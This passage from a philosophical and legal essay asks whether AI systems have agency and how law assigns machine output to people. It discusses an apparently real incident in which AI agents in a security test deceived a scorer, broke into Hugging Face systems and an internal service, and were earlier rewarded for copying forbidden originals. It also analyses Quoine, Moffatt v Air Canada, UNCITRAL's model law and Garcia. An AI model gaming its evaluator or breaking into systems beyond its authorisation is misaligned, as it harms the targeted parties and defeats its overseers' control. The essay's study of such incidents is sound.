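Rehak is right that unexpected behaviour isn't enough for agency. But "design decision" is too broad if it includes every result a designer failed to prevent. Nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents should misunderstand the scorer, even though OpenAI decided to run the tests. Operators' ability to correct a system doesn't rule out agency either, because employers also retrain staff who have picked up bad habits.

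Better evidence for agency comes from how behaviour changes when circumstances do. The payroll program would go on making the same mistake if its makers blocked the second payment. The agents tried several ways to deceive the scorer, and shifted their efforts when one seemed more promising. An agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the programs in the test. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. (METR notes that the agent's transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.) Together, such changes are strong evidence of thin agency, but they are evidence of intentional agency only if beliefs and aims that explain behaviour this well are real.

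It is less clear how many of the agents had an aim beyond following the others. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, so some may have taken other agents' messages as instructions. Of 533 agents active on the message board before and during the attack, more than 90 per cent soon joined in.

### Aims that came from people

Rehak argues that an AI system can't have its own intentions because people set its goals from outside. He says engineers first used "autonomous" for machines that had some flexibility in how they reached a goal, but not in which goal they pursued. He therefore prefers "automated driving" to "autonomous driving".

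People set many of one another's goals too. A baker may bring up her son to take over the shop, and by thirty he wants this himself, though he may pursue it in ways she dislikes. So a goal that came from other people can still belong to the one who pursues it. But its origin can affect blame. If a hypnotist had overnight given a man the wish to rob a bank, people might agree that he wanted the money and still hesitate to hold him responsible.

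Rehak also holds that agency requires an internal representation of the situation, a real possibility of acting otherwise, a conscious decision and, in the end, responsibility. Someone could reject machine agency on any of these grounds, regardless of where the goals came from. His claim that AI systems have no internal representation at all is hard to reconcile with experiments such as Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "France" for "China" inside a model. He has a stronger argument in the requirement of a conscious decision, because the break-in provides no evidence that the agents were conscious.

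OpenAI's account of the training shows how a general goal can come from people while a particular way of pursuing it does not. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that forbidden probing of the computer environment increased during part of the training. **The break-in was contrary to OpenAI's instructions but in line with some of what its training had rewarded.**

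A theory like Millikan's can explain this. Doing a task properly and getting the reward nearly always went together, as stop signs and blue sky did in the carmaker's photographs. An internal state that led an agent to look for a way round the rules might have survived because doing so earned rewards. That state's function would come from people, because they chose the rewards, even though nobody chose the function. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to find out what "motives" drive such incidents and how training and deployment produce them. That aim makes sense only if a motive can belong to a system and still come from people.

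### Who answers for the break-in

There is a strong case that OpenAI bears much of the responsibility, whether or not its agents had aims of their own. The company knew that such agents could cause trouble. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. In early July, the company found that agents had taken control of one of its internal services. It took the service offline, made some changes and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not recognised the message board's significance.

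OpenAI also chose the conditions that made the attack more likely. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. In later tests, the tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service. This shows that the company had ways to make an attack much less likely. The agents may still have had aims, since people also behave better when someone is checking.

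Rehak worries that calling AI systems agents distracts from the organisations that build and use them. OpenAI's report gives some support to this worry where it describes the incident as an "automated agent collective" acting without authorisation. But agency in the machine doesn't have to reduce anyone else's responsibility. If a school leaves a class of twelve-year-olds alone in a chemistry laboratory and they start a fire on purpose, the children's intentions do not excuse the school. Equally, a company isn't automatically to blame whenever a mere tool causes harm, because it may have taken every reasonable precaution. (Courts have their own rules for deciding liability.)

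| Position | Thin agency | Intentional agency | Moral agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle and Deacon | Only as a way of speaking about people's purposes | Not from running a program | No |
| Inherited meaning | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Left open | Not of the kind a speaker needs | Left open |
| Meaning from training | Yes | Possible, if states guide behaviour towards aims | Needs a further premise |
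| Interpretationism | Yes | Yes, if beliefs and aims explain behaviour well | Needs a further premise |
| Enactivism | Only with borrowed goals | Not while nothing is at stake for the system | No |
| Hayles | Yes | Machines interpret, but not as people do | "Ethical agents", with responsibility left to people |
| Johnson | Can allow it | No | No, but systems are moral entities |
| Floridi and Sanders | Yes | Not required | Accountable but not responsible |
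| Floridi's later view | Yes | No | Not as responsibility |
| Attah | Can allow it | A weak communicative kind | Doesn't follow |
| Rehak | Flexible about means only | No | No |

After the incident, OpenAI shut down the research model and locked its weights away. Floridi and Sanders could call this restraining an accountable agent, while Johnson and Rehak could compare it to withdrawing a faulty product. Under either description, the shutdown isn't a punishment, because OpenAI didn't need the model to understand what it had done wrong.

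The best evidence for moral agency is that the agents seemed to recognise moral reasons. METR reports that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research. At least one refused, and in METR's paraphrase of its reasoning, it called the activity malicious. A LessWrong commenter discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quoted this paraphrase and suggested that people should honour and remember such "virtuous agents".

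One refusal doesn't show that the agent understood the reason it gave, because it had learned from a lot of text in which people call such attacks malicious and refuse to take part. Researchers could run the same situation many times, changing only whether Hugging Face had agreed to the attack. If the agent regularly joined in when the company had agreed and refused when it hadn't, that would be evidence that consent affected its decision. A critic could still say that it was following a rule about permission without understanding why consent matters.

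## How the law assigns a machine's words and choices to people

Courts have to decide who is responsible for a machine's output even when philosophers disagree about whether the machine means anything or acts for reasons. If a program sells something at an absurd price, or a chatbot misinforms a customer, somebody has lost money and wants it back. Judges and lawmakers have generally assigned the output to a person or company. Some of their rules depend on what a particular person knew or intended, but many don't.

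### Thirteen trades in the night

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered trades that computer programs made on 19 April 2017. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange. B2C2, an English company, traded there with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had written almost alone.

The software normally worked out its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Boonen foresaw that there might sometimes be too few orders to work from, so he gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether it sold. (He had started with a far higher figure and cut it to 50 and then to 10.) The market rate in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin. The trades came about in four steps:

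1. On 13 April, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to the program that placed its own orders. By Quoine's estimate, that program was responsible for about 98 per cent of the market-making trades on the exchange, which keep buyers and sellers supplied with offers. It could no longer read prices elsewhere, so it stopped placing new orders for ether and bitcoin.
2. The existing orders gradually ran out.
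3. Two customers had borrowed ether. With so few orders left, the exchange's software calculated that they might not be able to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.
4. B2C2's software had too little to work from and used Boonen's fallback price. Its offers became the cheapest ones left, and the exchange matched them with the two customers' orders.

In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the usual rate it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued it for breach of contract.

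The court held that these trades were binding contracts even though no person knew beforehand that they would happen or at what price. It cited an English case about insurance software, in which the judge compared automatic contracts with a ticket machine. The owner makes an offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and a customer accepts by putting money in. The owner has to decide to run the machine but doesn't have to think about each customer. In the same way, B2C2 could make a contract that nobody there had specifically intended.

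### Whose knowledge counted

Quoine argued that the contracts rested on a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side knew it. Under equity, a more flexible set of rules, a court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. For instance, if a seller writes a price "per pound" when he means "per piece", a buyer who knows the market and notices the slip can't hold him to it. When two programs make the contract, no person is there to notice such a mistake.

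Quoine asked the judges to imagine the traders meeting face to face on the floor of an exchange. Four of the five judges rejected this as artificial, because the parties had chosen to trade through programs and given up the chance to check each deal. These judges looked instead at what the programmer knew.

They did so because B2C2's software was *deterministic*, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input and did just what its programmer had programmed it to do, without developing responses of its own. Explaining why it had asked for 10 bitcoin therefore meant explaining why Boonen chose that number. The majority asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to take advantage of that. They also counted anything he learned before the contract was made, so a programmer who discovers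 a fault can't leave the software running to exploit it and then claim not to have known.

On this test, Boonen had done nothing wrong. The trial judge had found that he set the price mainly to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. Boonen thought trades at that price were unlikely, and he didn't know about Quoine's fault. The majority also rejected Quoine's argument because, in their view, the customers had mistakenly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the contract.

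The majority's reasoning resembles Deacon's view that people express themselves through computers, and it fits a program whose author typed in the price. But even with this program, Boonen decided only part of what happened. He chose the figure of 10, but nobody decided to sell 309 ether to two customers in trouble.

Lord Mance, who dissented, agreed that the mistake was not about a term of the contracts, but thought that equity could still undo the trades. He asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought. Boonen had in effect answered this at 6.15 the next morning, when he e-mailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought B2C2 could not fairly keep a windfall that it had recognised at once as the result of an error. The majority replied that the e-mail came after the contracts, and that a man who had planned to exploit such a fault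 would hardly have reported it.

Mance objected that the majority's test demanded unrealistic foresight. Boonen would have failed it only if he had foreseen these particular errors or known that any trade at his price would be a mistake. Computers, Mance wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". The majority's approach gives traders more certainty that a completed deal will stand, and Quoine's terms had described filled orders as irreversible. Neither the majority nor Mance needed to decide whether the software itself meant anything by its offers.

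### When no programmer chose the price

Suppose B2C2 had instead trained a neural network on years of past trades, with profit as the reward. Nobody typed in a fallback price, but when the orders run out, the network offers ether at 10 bitcoin.

The network fits only one of the majority's two explanations of "deterministic". If the weights are fixed and the software adds no randomness, the network always gives the same output for the same input. But no programmer chose its response to an empty market. The majority's argument depends on finding a person who had a reason for the price, and knowing that the network would quote 10 bitcoin every time doesn't help anyone find that person.

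A court could still use part of the test. The majority required a programmer to know only about a type of mistake, not its details. If the developers saw in trials that the network earned most of its money from other people's technical faults, and released it anyway, they could well have known enough. The majority also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program, such as an employee who saw the strange prices and did nothing.

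But if the developers had no idea and everyone was asleep, there might be no one with the necessary knowledge. A company could then be safer from a claim of mistake because it understood its own system less well. The court quoted two commentators, Low and Mik, who warned against a rule that would make anyone who trades by algorithm immune to such claims. The trial judge expected the law to develop further, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but he didn't say whether the computer's knowledge would then count.

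Mance's test is easier to apply to the trained network, because it doesn't depend on how the price came about. But it wouldn't help the other side if a network learned to profit from a fault so subtle that no human trader, even knowing all the facts, would notice anything odd about the deal.

### A chatbot's wrong answer about fares

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back. The airline offered reduced fares to bereaved passengers, and a chatbot on the site wrote that they could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt applied in time, but Air Canada refused to pay, even though one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

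In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, called this argument "remarkable" and wrote that it in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". In his view, the chatbot was just part of the website, and Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

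Moffatt won by showing *negligent misrepresentation*. This required that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Nobody at Air Canada had to intend the statement, believe it or even know about it. The airline was at fault because it didn't take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

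Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental development of earlier law, which focused on people's liability for tools they had programmed in advance. The step may be even smaller, because Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and an employee may have written the misleading sentence beforehand. Rivers's reasoning would apply equally to a sentence composed by a language model, but he didn't explain how much care would have been enough. This omission matters more for a language model, because no company can test every answer it might give.

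Philosophers who disagree about meaning could all accept this result. Green would say that the chatbot's sentence had its ordinary English meaning and was false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would have to say that it was not strictly false, because it meant nothing. But they could still say that Air Canada misled its customers by putting the chatbot in front of them, because things without meaning can mislead people. A worn track across a hotel's lawn, for example, can lead guests to expect a path to the beach.

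### Assigning an action to whoever used the system

In July 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works to harmonise trade law, completed its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template that countries can choose to enact. It covers both deterministic systems and systems whose output nobody can predict exactly, including many AI systems.

Article 7 determines whose action it is when a system makes an offer or carries out another step in a contract. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose, and a surprising result alone doesn't change that. UNCITRAL's official guide (2025) lists facts that can help identify the user, such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user doesn't have to know about the system's individual operations, and a court doesn't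 have to find out what the user was thinking.

Even after a machine's output is attributed to a person, other rules of contract law may depend on what somebody knew, as the rules on mistake did in the Singapore case *Quoine*. UNCITRAL's working group considered a separate provision on state of mind. One suggestion was that a person's state of mind could be inferred from how the system was designed and the circumstances in which somebody put it to use. The drafters left the matter to judges, so the Model Law doesn't replace the majority's approach in *Quoine*.

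Countries can also enact an optional rule, article 8, for unexpected actions. Suppose a wholesaler's trained pricing system offers a café a £900 coffee machine for £9. Under article 7 the offer is the wholesaler's, however surprised its staff are. Under article 8 the café can't rely on the offer if two conditions hold:

- The wholesaler could not reasonably have expected its system to make the offer.
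- The café knew, or should have known, that the wholesaler didn't expect it.

The rule suits trained systems well because no one has to find a programmer who chose the figure of £9. It is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's. But it doesn't specify *when* the café must have known. If the café's own software had placed the order overnight, its staff would have learned of the price only in the morning, as Boonen did.

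UNCITRAL's guide describes automated systems as tools with "no independent will or legal personality", and explains that the Model Law avoids the word "autonomous" so as not to suggest otherwise. The guide doesn't argue for this view, and article 7 doesn't depend on it. Even if a pricing system had aims of its own, a country could still have good reasons to hold the wholesaler to the system's offers.

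Others have since started building on the Model Law. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new template meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt UNCITRAL's more recent texts. In 2025, the European Law Institute adopted model rules for digital assistants that help consumers make contracts. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner are drafting terms that businesses could use in their own agreements, but the institute had not approved their May 2026 draft (*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, 2026).

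### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

Air Canada tried to distance itself from its chatbot's words, whereas Character Technologies wanted the law to protect its chatbots' words as speech. The company makes Character.AI, an app on which people talk to AI characters. A mother sued it after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, she alleged that his conversations with a chatbot inspired by *Game of Thrones* had caused his death. (FIRE is an American free-speech group.)

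The company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case on free speech grounds under the First Amendment. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) explains that the company compared its chatbots to the computer-controlled characters in video games. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the mother's main claims. She wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", which left the question open while the case went on.

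The Free Speech Center reports that Conway also allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". This seems hard to reconcile with her refusal to call the output speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, also points out that if the company doesn't claim to be the publisher of the output, its own role under the First Amendment is unclear.

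A right that belongs to listeners might not depend on whether anyone meant the words, though Siraganian rejects this kind of argument. But anyone relying on a right to receive *speech* still has to explain what makes a chatbot's output speech. One answer is that people use chatbots to communicate and learn. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) described AI as an "integral and pervasive tool for communication". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised the ruling. The case has since settled, so a higher court will not use it to answer the question.

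A final decision would not have settled where the meaning of a chatbot's words comes from. A court could protect the output for the sake of its readers, just as the law protects printed books without assuming that the paper thinks. It could also refuse to protect words that everyone agrees are meaningful, such as a swindler's promises.

### Why a company can answer for words it did not mean

The rulings and rules differ in how far they depend on what anybody was thinking.

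| Ruling or rule | Whose knowledge or intention matters |
|---|---|
| *Quoine*, on whether there were contracts | Nobody's, as far as the particular trades are concerned |
| *Quoine* majority, on mistake | The programmer's, or that of whoever was running the program |
| Lord Mance, on mistake | That of a reasonable trader who knew the facts |
| *Moffatt* | Nobody's, but the airline had to take reasonable care |
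| Model Law, article 7 | Nobody's |
| Model Law, article 8 | What the two sides knew or could reasonably have expected |
| *Garcia* | Left open |

**The law can assign words to a company for reasons of fairness and incentive without deciding where their meaning comes from.** Suppose an Air Canada employee had given Moffatt the same wrong information by telephone. The airline might well have had to pay, but nobody would conclude that the employee meant nothing by her words or that their meaning belonged to the airline. So Moffatt's victory doesn't show that the chatbot's meaning came from the airline, or that the chatbot had any meaning of its own.

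It was fair to make Air Canada pay because it had put the chatbot on its website, and its customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. A company that has to pay for wrong answers also has a reason to check and correct them. A chatbot has no money to compensate anyone. Searle and Hayles could both accept these reasons, which concern who should bear a loss. That is a narrower question than who is morally to blame for it.

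A theory of meaning is more likely to affect the result under a rule that depends on what somebody knew. Suppose a trained trading system regularly detects other traders' errors, trades with them before they notice, and stops when they correct the errors. No employee of the company that runs it is aware of this. An interpretationist could say that the system knows about the errors, because crediting it with that knowledge explains its trades well. A court that agreed would have to decide whether to treat the system's knowledge as the company's. A court that instead followed Searle, or UNCITRAL's description of such systems as tools without a will, would probably conclude that nobody knew, and the other traders could lose their claim. Mance's test would let a court avoid the issue, provided a reasonable trader would have recognised the errors.
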